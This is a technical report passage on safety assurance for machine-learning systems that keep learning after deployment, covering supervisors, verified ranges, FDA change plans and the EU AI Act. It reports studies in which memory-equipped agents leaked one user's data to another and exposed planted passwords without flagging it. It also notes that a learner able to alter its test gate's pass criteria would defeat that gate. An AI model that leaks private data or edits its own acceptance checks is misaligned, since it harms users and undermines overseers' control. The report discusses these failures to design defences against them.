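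Forbidding dangerous actions creates another problem, because the system then collects no data about them. TR 5469 raises this problem and warns about systems that adjust an industrial process at random while connected to it, but cites no accident. Developers can let the system explore in a simulator or on isolated equipment, then freeze the result and test it. If the system keeps exploring in service, developers can test the limits on what it may try, but it may still try a new action within those limits.

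The effects can also outlast the experiment, even after the equipment is restored to its earlier state. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey, points out that an agent may retain the consequences of a failed attempt in its memory, its skills or the procedure it uses to update itself.

### Memories that grow with ordinary use

An agent's memory can cause harm even when nobody teaches the agent anything false. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant in a medical practice that stores notes about one patient's diabetes treatment. Months later, a different patient with diabetes asks about medication, and the assistant includes the first patient's details in its reply.

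This effect is hard to measure because an agent's work may itself become more sensitive over time. The researchers ran an email agent on a mailbox from the period when the energy company Enron was approaching collapse, and violations accumulated even for an agent with no memory. They therefore saved copies of the memory every 200 interactions and gave the agent the same 40 requests with each copy. They counted a violation only if the answer was unsafe with the memory, safe without it, and traceable to something the agent had stored.

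Violations generally rose as the memory grew. In two simulated offices, designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30% to 50% of requests, while a design that favoured recent material often stayed between 10% and 20%. Shuffling the order of past interactions didn't remove the trend, so the accumulated content was the main cause. These rates are much higher than an office would see because the researchers chose requests likely to cause trouble. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates.

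Agents that work directly on a user's computer showed a similar pattern. As routine notes built up to 20,000 tokens, the agents exposed planted passwords more often in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4 did so in only two of 20 test tasks (10%) on one platform and six of 20 (30%) on another, so the difference between platforms rests on a small sample. No agent flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

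Testing the agent with an empty memory would miss most of this. Developers could do better by loading several months of realistic history before the test, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did, and this can be done offline. But each customer's agent will build a different memory, and a few may turn out much worse than the rest. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that severe losses were concentrated in a few of the paths along which agents developed, so average performance could improve while some agents got much worse.

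That study also examined agents that tested each proposed change to themselves before accepting it. The test results agreed with performance on new tasks only about 56% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Stricter acceptance rules led to fewer regressions but did not make the tests better at distinguishing good changes from bad ones.

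## Limiting what a learning component can do

Engineers who want to keep online learning without checking every update try to make a safety argument that holds whatever the component learns to do, so that no update can invalidate it.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but can't verify a faster one. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person sorted by hand in its place.

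This works because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one. On the truck, engineers have to either find something equally easy to check or keep the learning component out of the safety function.

### Keeping the learner out of the safety function

The truck's route planner could learn the quickest routes and the best cruising speeds, while a laser scanner and a fixed program perform the protective stop. Updating the planner would then not change the stop function that was tested.

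Engineers have to show that the two are independent. The 61508 Association's checklist treats all the software as safety-related unless the design ensures that failures in non-safety functions can't harm the safety functions. It calls for separate memory, processor time, and input and output, with a documented justification. Engineers also need to check the truck's sensors, power supply and brakes for independence.

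| What the two share | How the planner could disturb the stop | What engineers would need to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors | It changes the scanner's settings | The planner can read the scanner's data but can't send it commands |
| Memory | It overwrites the stop's program or data | Hardware blocks the planner from writing there |
| Processor time | A long training step delays the stop | The stop meets its deadline with the planner at full load |
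| Power | Training draws so much current that the voltage drops | The stop has its own supply, or the brakes engage when power fails |
| Motor and brakes | It drives the motor while the stop is braking | The stop signal always cuts power to the motor |

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built this kind of separation into a small rover. A hypervisor divided one computer into two parts. One part ran the safety program and had sole control of the laser scanner and the motors. The other ran a neural network and had the camera and the internet connection. Each part had its own processor cores, memory and ports, and they exchanged data through two one-way buffers. More than 99% of messages made the round trip within 10 microseconds.

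The two parts still shared a circuit board, and the safety part ran on Linux with a standard robotics package, which sometimes behaved unexpectedly. The rover is a useful model for dividing up a computer, but a SIL 2 claim would need much more evidence about the software in the safety part.

Separation also preserves test evidence. If the fixed stop has run for 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, that record still applies after an update to the planner, as long as the trucks keep encountering similar scenes. The record is weaker evidence if the planner starts sending them through a busier part of the building.

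### When the learner needs the protection more often

A perfectly isolated learner can still make the truck more dangerous. Suppose a separate safety function stops the truck before it drives off the edge of the loading dock. Ordinary navigation keeps the truck well away from the edge, so each truck needs this function only 0.1 times a year. Its probability of failure on demand is 0.01. The hazard rate is the demand rate multiplied by that probability:

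0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year

The planner then learns that driving along the edge saves a few seconds, and demands rise to 0.8 a year:

0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 a year

Across 1,000 trucks, that means eight falls from the dock each year instead of one, even though the safety function is as reliable as before. To return to one fall a year, engineers would have to cut the function's probability of failure to 0.00125. If demands rose above one a year, the high demand targets would apply instead.

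Demands are easier to count than dangerous failures because the truck can log every emergency stop at the dock. The fleet would normally log about two stops a week, and about 15 after the change. If the manufacturer set an alarm at eight in one week, chance alone would trigger it about once in 20 years, but the new routes would almost certainly trigger it in the first week. The manufacturer could then restore the last approved planner. Detection would be slower at a single site with 20 trucks, where demands would rise from two a year to 16 and the increase might take a few months to notice.

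A fixed rule can prevent the problem more directly. If a verified program rejects every route within two metres of the edge, the planner can't learn to use one. But engineers can write such rules only for the shortcuts they anticipate.

### Supervision and the switching rule

When a learning component has to control the dangerous motion itself, it needs a supervisor. In the Simplex design, the supervisor consists of a monitor and a simple fallback controller. The learning component normally controls the machine, and the fallback takes over when the monitor finds that the machine is close to a state from which the fallback could not recover it. Run-time assurance is a broader term for methods of this kind.

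As Sha explains, the monitor only needs to check that the machine will still be recoverable after carrying out a command. The command doesn't have to be the best one, or even a sensible one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the long-used control laws of the Boeing 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

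Suppose the learner controls the truck's speed and the fallback is to brake to a standstill. The monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. If the monitor lets the learner continue now, braking may not begin for T = 0.3 seconds.

The learner might accelerate during that time. With a current speed v and a maximum acceleration A, the truck travels vT + ½AT² and reaches a speed of v + AT. Braking at a deceleration b then takes a further (v + AT)²/(2b). Meanwhile, a person may be walking towards the truck at speed u until it stops. With a margin m for errors in the measured distance, the fallback has to take over when that distance is no more than

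D = vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/(2b) + u(T + (v + AT)/b) + m

The value of b must be the braking that engineers can guarantee even with a full load on a wet floor. The table assumes 2 m/s² for b, 1 m/s² for A and 0.1 metres for m.

| Truck speed | Switching distance, stationary obstacle | Switching distance, person approaching at 1.6 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 m/s | 0.9 m | 2.4 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.1 m | 4.4 m |
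| 3 m/s | 3.8 m | 6.9 m |

None of the learner's parameters appear in the formula, so the rule holds after any update. The formula does depend on the maximum acceleration, A, so the motor or a fixed limiter has to enforce that maximum. If engineers forgot that the learner could accelerate, they would calculate a distance of 3.8 metres instead of 4.4 metres for a person approaching a truck at 2 m/s.

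Nesti and colleagues knowingly made a similar simplification when they balanced a pendulum. They write that the monitor should check the predicted next state, because one bad command could push the pendulum beyond recovery. However, their monitor checked only the current state, because computing time was limited and the problem never occurred in their tests. This was reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but the truck's safety case would have to include the prediction.

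A formula is enough for a truck moving in a straight line, but with more complicated motion, the monitor may have to calculate every state the machine could reach in the next few moments. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) applies this approach to Simplex, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends it as a basis for switching decisions. Nesti and colleagues caution that it may need too much memory and processing for some real-time systems, and that it scales poorly to machines with many variables.

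### Frequent switching and overcautious limits

The truck's switching distance falls as the truck slows, so the monitor may return control to the learner before the truck has stopped. If the truck approaches a pallet at 2 m/s, the fallback takes over at 2.1 metres. On a dry floor, where the brakes achieve 4 m/s², the truck has slowed to 1 m/s by the time it is 1.3 metres away. The switching distance at that speed is only 0.9 metres, so the monitor returns control to the learner, which may accelerate again. The truck could lurch towards the pallet in short bursts and shift its load. Alternating between two controllers can even make a machine unstable.

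The usual remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning control to the learning component than for taking it away. The monitor for Nesti and colleagues' pendulum calculated an index that was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region where the fallback could certainly recover. The fallback took over at 1 and kept control until the index fell below 0.1. A person had to acknowledge each of the rover's safety stops before the network could drive again.

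Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid abrupt switching by blending the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is well inside its limits and rises smoothly to 1 at the edge of the safe region. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. The computer repeatedly simulates that turn from the current position to check that the aircraft would stay within its limits.

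A truck that brakes whenever somebody is within 4.4 metres would get little done in a busy warehouse. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) states that the freedom a Simplex design can give the main controller depends on how tightly engineers have certified the region where the fallback works. The paper's method enlarges that region for mobile robots by choosing among several fallbacks. TR 5469, as reissued by the Bureau of Indian Standards, warns that simple limits can restrict a learner until it merely imitates the limiter, which removes the reason for having a learner. The truck's monitor could lower the permitted speed in stages as people come closer, as the rover's did, and brake fully only at the last stage.

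### Tests of supervised controllers

Many supervisors have been successfully tested on controllers that were not learning at the time. In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested theirs on a modified F-16 with a human pilot, who deliberately tried to break the limits. The supervisor completed all 14 test points. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits of 5,700 and 6,920 metres but exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g. In the engineers' simplified model, capping the command prevented any overshoot, but the real controls responded with a delay. Because a model can omit such effects, a proof based on it needs a safety margin.

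*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes simulations in which a neural network flew the same aircraft and a supervisor prevented violations after engineers tuned the supervisor's parameters. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used drones to test neural controllers with limits on position and speed. These results are relevant to online learning because a good supervisor shouldn't depend on how the controller works. However, a learner that runs for months may produce stranger commands than a pilot does in five flights.

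Nesti and colleagues' rover also used a frozen network. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of it, the safety program triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the program limited the rover's speed, and the rover finished its course without hitting anything.

In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) trained a controller to walk a four-legged robot in a simulator, then let it continue learning on the real robot in 20 runs of 15 seconds. Whenever the robot neared its limits, a fallback based on a physical model took over for a set time, and the learner also trained on the fallback's actions. The robot stayed within its limits in all the runs the researchers plotted, including the first. By the last run, it could walk safely with the fallback switched off. The trial lasted only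 five minutes in total, so it tested the principle but provides very little evidence about the failure rate.

Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, compared several designs on a simulated robot crossing rough, icy ground among moving obstacles:

| Design | Result | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two learners without a fallback | One fell, one collided | — |
| Learner with an earlier run-time assurance design | Fell | — |
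| Learner with Neural Simplex, another earlier design | Collided | — |
| New fallback alone | Finished | 55.5 s |
| Learner with the new fallback | Finished | 45.3 s |

The most important result here is that two of the supervised robots failed. Mao and colleagues argue that designs like these assume a safe fallback, and that this assumption becomes doubtful when real conditions differ greatly from the fallback's model. The truck would have the same problem if worn brakes could no longer slow it at 2 m/s², because every distance in its switching table would be too short.

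The new fallback recalculates its physical model from the latest sensor readings, as does the one in *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025). This helps on ice but makes the trusted part of the system more complicated. Engineers could still verify the fallback as a fixed calculation, as they would a Kalman filter, but they would also have to verify the equation-solving software. Cao and colleagues found their robot's solver less consistent than an alternative, but they didn't use the alternative in the real-time tests, partly because connecting it would have added delay. The proof also requires a limit on the model's error. Mao and colleagues concede that this limit can't always be guaranteed in unpredictable surroundings, and they add a mechanism that estimates the error and compensates for it.

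With the learner, the robot finished 18% faster and used 19% less energy than with the fallback alone. In a simulated pole-balancing task, the fallback took over less often as the learner trained, and rarely after the 50th run. Learning can therefore reduce the demand on a safety function as well as increase it, depending partly on what the learner is rewarded for. For example, a reward for speed alone would encourage a truck controller to drive right up to the switching distance.

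### Learning inside a verified range

Engineers can do without a switch if they prove in advance that every value the learner could reach is safe. Let θ be the learnt parameters, Θ the permitted set and X the set of operating conditions. The condition is

for every θ in Θ and every x in X, the system is safe

A fixed program then limits each update by replacing any value outside Θ with the nearest permitted one. The proof must also cover every sequence of permitted values, because θ changes during operation and switching between settings that are each stable can still make the system unstable.

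Suppose the truck's speed controller learns one gain, k. At each step, the difference e between the actual speed and the target becomes

e′ = (1 − kg)e

Here g is how strongly the truck responds, which varies from 0.5 with a heavy load to 1.5 when empty. Engineers let the learner vary k only between 0.2 and 1.2. Then kg lies between 0.1 and 1.8, so the factor 1 − kg lies between −0.8 and 0.9. The error therefore shrinks by at least 10% at every step, even if the learner changes k each time. If the learner could raise k to 1.4, the factor for an empty truck would be −1.1. The error would then grow by 10% a step, and the truck would alternate between going too fast and too slow.

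This proof takes a few lines and covers every future update, but it assumes that g stays between 0.5 and 1.5 and that the truck has no other important dynamics. The second kind of assumption failed in Rohrs's simulations. NASA's F-15 flights showed that a vehicle with a bounded learner can still handle badly, so engineers have to prove the specific property they need.

The approach resembles the way IEC 61508 treats configuration data, the settings that adapt standard software to a particular installation. The 61508 Association's checklist requires engineers to express such data as permitted ranges and authorised combinations, and to protect it against out-of-range values, corruption and unauthorised changes. A manufacturer could argue that its release authorises the whole range, so that learning only selects among approved settings. The release would also have to cover combinations of settings,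 because two gains that are each safe alone may be unsafe together.

Three gains with 100 possible values each give a million combinations, which a computer can check one by one. For a depth network with 20 million weights, the number of combinations would be more than six million digits long even if each weight had only two possible values. Engineers would instead need a general proof covering every permitted set of weights. Formal verification already struggles with large networks when the weights are fixed, as Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023).

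Narrowing the range allowed for each weight doesn't help much. If a layer computes a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, each no larger than 1, a change of 0.001 in every weight could change the result by 1. If that result is a distance in metres, keeping the error below 10 centimetres would limit each weight to a change of 0.0001, so the component could learn very little.

Limiting a network's output is often easier than limiting its weights. The last step in the rover's network kept every speed command between −1 and 1 m/s, whatever the weights were. Nesti and colleagues relied on this when they made the safety zones at the rover's sides smaller than the one in front. However, the limit was in the untrusted half of the computer, and their simulated attack bypassed it by multiplying the output afterwards. The rover didn't crash, but a limit that a safety argument relies on should be in the verified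 part.

### Functions without a simple supervisor

All these supervisors need a trustworthy measurement. The truck's monitor compares the switching distance with the measured distance to a person, so it fails if that measurement comes from a depth network that has learnt something wrong. To check whether the network has missed a pedestrian, the monitor would have to detect the pedestrian itself, which is the difficult task the network was meant to do.

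The truck can partly avoid this because it can stop for any solid object. A laser scanner measures distance without recognising the object, and Nesti and colleagues point out that certified scanners are available. But a scanner that sweeps a single plane at ankle height would miss a load sticking out of a rack at chest height. A car on a motorway can't brake hard for every drifting plastic bag, so its supervisor would need to recognise objects too.

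Designers could use a second neural network as the monitor. TR 5469 permits this, but engineers then have to consider how independent the monitor is from the main system. Suppose each network misses one person in 1,000. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss one person in a million. If the second network also missed 10% of the people the first one missed, perhaps because both were trained on too few examples of reflective jackets, both would miss one person in 10,000. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception and favours different algorithms or types of sensor, because copies of the same system tend to share faults.

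The fallback may also be unsafe. Stopping is usually safe in an aisle, but a truck that stops in a fire doorway blocks people's escape, and one that brakes hard on a ramp may lose its load. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) proposes checking the fallback's actions at run time instead of requiring engineers to verify it beforehand. This could help where a verified fallback is hard to build, but the system still needs a safe action to take when the check fails. If the truck has neither a safe action nor an independent way to detect people, its depth network has to stay frozen between releases.

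## Approving future changes in advance

Before the first sale, the truck's manufacturer could ask an assessor to approve a class of changes to the depth network, along with the procedure for making them. For each later change, engineers would have to show that it belongs to the class and that they followed the procedure.

Engineers can do much of the impact analysis in advance. But nobody can predict how the next network will behave, so the procedure has to include tests that a bad network would fail. Because the next network doesn't exist yet, the assessor is in effect approving those tests.

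### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked out in detail how to approve future changes in advance. It has three main routes for authorising a medical device. The riskiest devices need premarket approval. Many others need 510(k) clearance, for which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. New kinds of lower-risk device can use the De Novo route. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, so later changes generally need another submission.

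FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan in 2019. Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan FDA has approved or cleared. FDA officials explained in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that the section covers every type of device, with or without AI, and that plans are optional.

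FDA issued its current guidance for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance covers all three routes. The guidance recommends the same three parts as the previous edition (FDA, 2024), which describes each part at length.

The description of modifications lists the planned changes. FDA recommends that it contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate, so a general promise to improve the algorithm would not be enough.

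The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will make and test each change, including data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the update itself. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. Engineers should compare each new version with both the original and the version before it. This guards against bio-creep, a gradual loss of performance over several updates that each seem acceptable. If a version misses the acceptance criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

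The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change on its own, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. For example, if the truck's manufacturer planned both a new camera and a retrained network, it would have to assess the retrained network with the old camera, the old network with the new camera, and the two changes together.

### What falls outside a plan

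Changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. FDA also expects most of them to leave the indications for use alone, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for. It illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices:

| Software | Change that the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms while sensitivity stays within a set margin | Claiming to predict a patient's instability before it starts |
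| Skin lesion analysis | Running on phones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Using a heat-sensing camera, or giving the software to patients |
| Ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
| Feeding tube check | Detecting more misplaced tubes and accepting images from more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |

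The approval depends closely on the method. In the ventilator example, the plan listed the change, but the manufacturer couldn't use the reference standard specified in its protocol and chose another, so the approval no longer applied. According to FDA, selling a device that departs from its plan would generally break the law, and the agency can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself will generally require a new submission too.

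Another rule prevents a slow decline from one product to the next. If a company's predicate device has a plan, the company has to compare its own device with the version that FDA reviewed, as it was before any changes were made under the plan. A later version can serve as a predicate only after FDA has cleared it in a new submission.

### Automatic and local updates

The plan has to state whether people or software will implement each change. It can include automatic changes, which FDA also calls continuous learning, but FDA says they add complexity. It suggests that manufacturers limit the range of automatic updates and discuss such plans with the agency before submitting an application.

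FDA's sense of continuous learning is broader than online learning. It includes a device that retrains itself and installs the new version after passing the tests in its protocol. Under the working test, that device learns offline, because a program makes a release decision about each version. Since FDA expects every change to meet acceptance criteria first, an automatic plan that follows the guidance will usually involve offline learning of this kind. An adaptive controller with a fully verified range might also fit within FDA's boundaries, though the guidance gives no example of one.

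The plan also has to state whether an update will be the same at every site. If it will differ, the manufacturer describes which conditions at a hospital justify a different version, and the labelling should tell users about site-specific changes. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer releases the retrained model only at the sites it suits.

Local versions may fit their patients better, but there is less evidence that each one is safe. Suppose a hospital treats 50 patients with the condition in a year and the retrained model harms none of them. With 95% confidence, this rules out only harm rates above about 6%. If 40 such hospitals shared one version and it harmed none of their 2,000 patients, that would rule out rates above 0.15%.

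### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans, although the counts differ. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%.

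A third count, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, runs to April 2026 and found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Those 22 and the 28 from 2024 total 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over three years. Poor records may explain part of the gap, since FDA's database and the individual device summaries did not match for nine of the 34. On any of these counts, most AI devices have no plan. In radiology, which has the most AI devices, about 4% of AI devices have one.

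Most changes in the radiology plans are ordinary offline releases, which involve retraining on new data, supporting more equipment or optimising the algorithm. When the 2024 guidance came out, Healthcare Dive reported that all AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not adapt in use.

The public summaries of the radiology plans didn't mention continuous performance monitoring or how much drift would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may include both, but a hospital can't check. Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers haven't yet been identified. One barrier may be that a company has to know what it will want to change, and how it will test the change, before it has much experience with the device in use.

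### One plan in use

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, from CT scans. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change control plan. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe the first update under that plan. Several of them work for the manufacturer, Imvaria.

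Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 makes a single change that the plan had specified, adding a second network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). The software combines the outputs of both networks. If any of the extra information is missing, it uses version 1 alone, as it did for 29 of the 300 test patients.

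The plan required version 2 to meet the original targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. It also required statistical confidence that version 2 was no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure.

| Result on the same 300 patients | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with the disease whom it detected, of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
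| Patients without the disease whom it cleared, of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

Version 2 passed. The versions disagreed on ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and wrong about two. If neither version were better, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time, so the improvement may be due to chance. The two patients whom only version 1 classified correctly were negative flips, a rate of 0.7%.

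The margin was generous enough that a version with sensitivity five points lower could have passed, although it would have missed about four more of the 83 patients with the disease.

The test patients were the same 300 whose results had supported the original authorisation, which made the comparison efficient because both versions analysed identical scans. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues kept these patients out of training, but acknowledge that the test was not a new independent validation. FDA asks manufacturers that reuse test data to explain how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. The records date from 2005 to 2018, so this test can't show how well version 2 handles drift since then.

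### The EU's rule for systems that continue to learn

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach with less detail. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to carry out a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market, and a new one after any "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

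Under Article 43, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn in service, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if they were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment". The provider also has to describe them in the technical documentation, along with the technical measures that keep the system compliant. Such changes do not require a new assessment, but the system still has to meet all the other requirements.

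The Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must determine a change in advance. The brake controller would be an easy case, because its maker can document the range it has verified. For the depth network, a provider could write that the weights will adapt to local lighting and that accuracy will improve, but this describes what the provider hopes will happen and would be a poor basis for an exemption. A stricter reading, which requires the provider to set limits it can test, fits better with the duty to document how the system will stay compliant.

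The FDA reviews every plan before the manufacturer can use it, whereas under the AI Act providers assess many kinds of high-risk system themselves, so planned changes may take effect without outside review. A warehouse company that substantially modified a high-risk system itself would take on the provider's duties, which is a good reason not to let local staff retrain a network informally.

Article 15 also requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its future inputs. Providers must also deal with any loops that remain. The truck could have such a loop if it used the depth network's output to choose which images to save. People the network failed to detect would never appear in the training data, so the next version would fail to detect them too. Saving some images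 at random would weaken the loop.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

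### A modification protocol for the truck

The truck's manufacturer could use the same structure for its depth network. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and an assessor would have to approve them before the first release.

| Part | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Permitted change | New weights for the depth network, at most twice a year. The network's design, the cameras, the output format and the trucks' speed limit stay the same. |
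| Data | The trucks save a fixed share of images at random, as well as those from emergency stops. Two people check each label. Test scenes come from warehouses that supplied no training images. |
| Acceptance | The network misses nobody in 3,000 new scenes for each of ten hazardous situations. On archived scenes, it stops wherever the first or the current release correctly stopped. A complete truck passes its braking test with a dummy. |
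| Staged release | The network runs in shadow mode across the fleet for 125 days, then controls ten trucks for two weeks and 100 trucks for four weeks before the full release. |
| Rollback | One confirmed failure to stop for a person, or nine manual emergency stops in a week among the 100 trucks, where three is normal. Trucks slow to 1 m/s and return to the complete previous configuration when they next park. |

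A new camera, a higher speed or a move outdoors would fall outside the protocol and need the full modification procedure. Even for a permitted change, a named person would sign the release after checking that the engineers had followed the protocol.

If the scenes are independent, 3,000 without a miss give 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than one person in 1,000 in that situation. But the network has to pass in all ten situations, which means 30,000 scenes without a miss. It has only a 5% chance of doing that if it misses one person in 10,000, and a 74% chance if it misses one in 100,000. The manufacturer should calculate these chances before approval, because engineers whose good network has failed will be tempted to relax the limit, and the approval would then no longer apply.

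The 125 days give 3 million truck-hours, the amount that the failure-free test requires for SIL 2. These hours count in full only if somebody would notice every failure. People can check the scenes where the new and current networks disagree about stopping, but this won't reveal a person whom both networks missed, so they also need to check a random sample of scenes.

The limit of nine emergency stops provides the kind of early warning that Picardi and colleagues recommend, by monitoring events that tend to come before accidents. Chance alone would cause nine or more stops in a week about once in five years. If the new network tripled the normal rate, the limit would detect the increase in the first week about 54% of the time, and within two weeks about 79% of the time.

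Rollback isn't always safe either. If the site made reflective jackets compulsory after the new network arrived, the old network might now be more dangerous than the new one. The trucks should stay at 1 m/s until somebody has checked that the old version still suits the site.

### Letting a machine run the protocol

Much of this protocol is mechanical, so a computer could carry out some of it. In *Runtime Certification* (2008), John Rushby observed that certifiers traditionally expect to examine a finished system, but an adaptive system may create or change its functions while running. He proposed basing certification on an explicit argument with goals and evidence, and letting the system gather part of the evidence during operation. For example, the truck's safety argument might depend on the floor being dry enough for the brakes to slow the truck at 2 m/s². A monitor could check this each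 time the truck brakes.

In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Denney, Pai and Habli proposed a related idea, linking the safety case to operational data so that new evidence can change the confidence in its claims and prompt a response. Picardi and colleagues give the example of a safety case that assumes a vehicle meets a certain kind of object once in ten hours. The system can count how often it reports that object and raise an alarm when the rate changes. They also suggest using context to catch errors, since a car that reads a 30 mph sign on a British motorway has probably misread it.

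These methods work best when the assumption is easy to measure, such as one about the truck's braking. The depth network's mistakes are harder to measure. Picardi and colleagues note that earlier work on updating safety cases during operation had not considered machine-learning components. Their method still relies on people to judge a change's impact, so it can't certify a retrained network automatically.

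An automated test gate, like the one that Cursor uses for Composer, is more practical. People would still have to decide several things before the gate could start work:

- which changes it may release
- which tests it runs, and the pass marks
- where the correct answers come from
- how much total risk of a wrong approval is acceptable
- when it must stop and call an engineer

Engineers would also have to verify the gate itself and prevent the learner from changing it, because the gate would be ineffective if the learner could alter the pass criteria.

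A gate saves the time people spend running tests and signing forms, but it can't speed up the collection of evidence. A computer that processes 1,000 images a second would get through the 30,000 test scenes in 50 minutes if each scene had 100 images. But if the gate handled a new candidate every five hours, as Composer's can, it would need 144,000 new labelled scenes a day to avoid reusing any. It also couldn't shorten the 125 days of shadow running.

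The manufacturer could shorten the tests enough for the truck to update itself ten times a second. At 1,000 images a second, the gate could then check only 100 per update. Even if the network made no mistakes on them, the test would rule out only error rates above about 3%, which is useless for a protective stop.

With a longer test, the truck has to run a frozen model while it waits for the result, so it is learning offline, as Composer does, however quickly new versions follow. The gate makes the learning safer, but it prevents the truck from adapting immediately to new data. The brake controller can do so without a gate because its engineers verified its whole range in advance.

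## What aviation, road, machinery and pharmaceutical rules permit

The modification protocol for the warehouse truck would not suit every industry, because each has its own rules on changing an approved system. In late 2026, aviation had detailed but non-binding guidance, and carmakers had a binding procedure for software updates. A law that mentions learning directly was weeks from applying to machine builders, and drug manufacturers were waiting for the final text of a guideline.

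### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper shows companies what EASA expects to require once it has written formal rules. It isn't binding, though EASA may refer to it when setting the terms of a particular certification project. It covers models that learn offline and are "frozen" at the time of approval, but not online learning. EASA doesn't explain this exclusion in the passage that states it.

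The likely reason is that developers can't finish learning assurance, the paper's main new concept, while the model is still learning. Learning assurance is the planned work of showing that they have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the model performs well enough on data it has not seen.

EASA's Issue 02 also restricts frozen models. Aviation engineers assign each item of software or hardware a level from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where an error has no effect on safety. EASA will at first accept models trained on labelled data at levels C to E only, and models trained on unlabelled data at level D only. The limit on online learning applies at every level.

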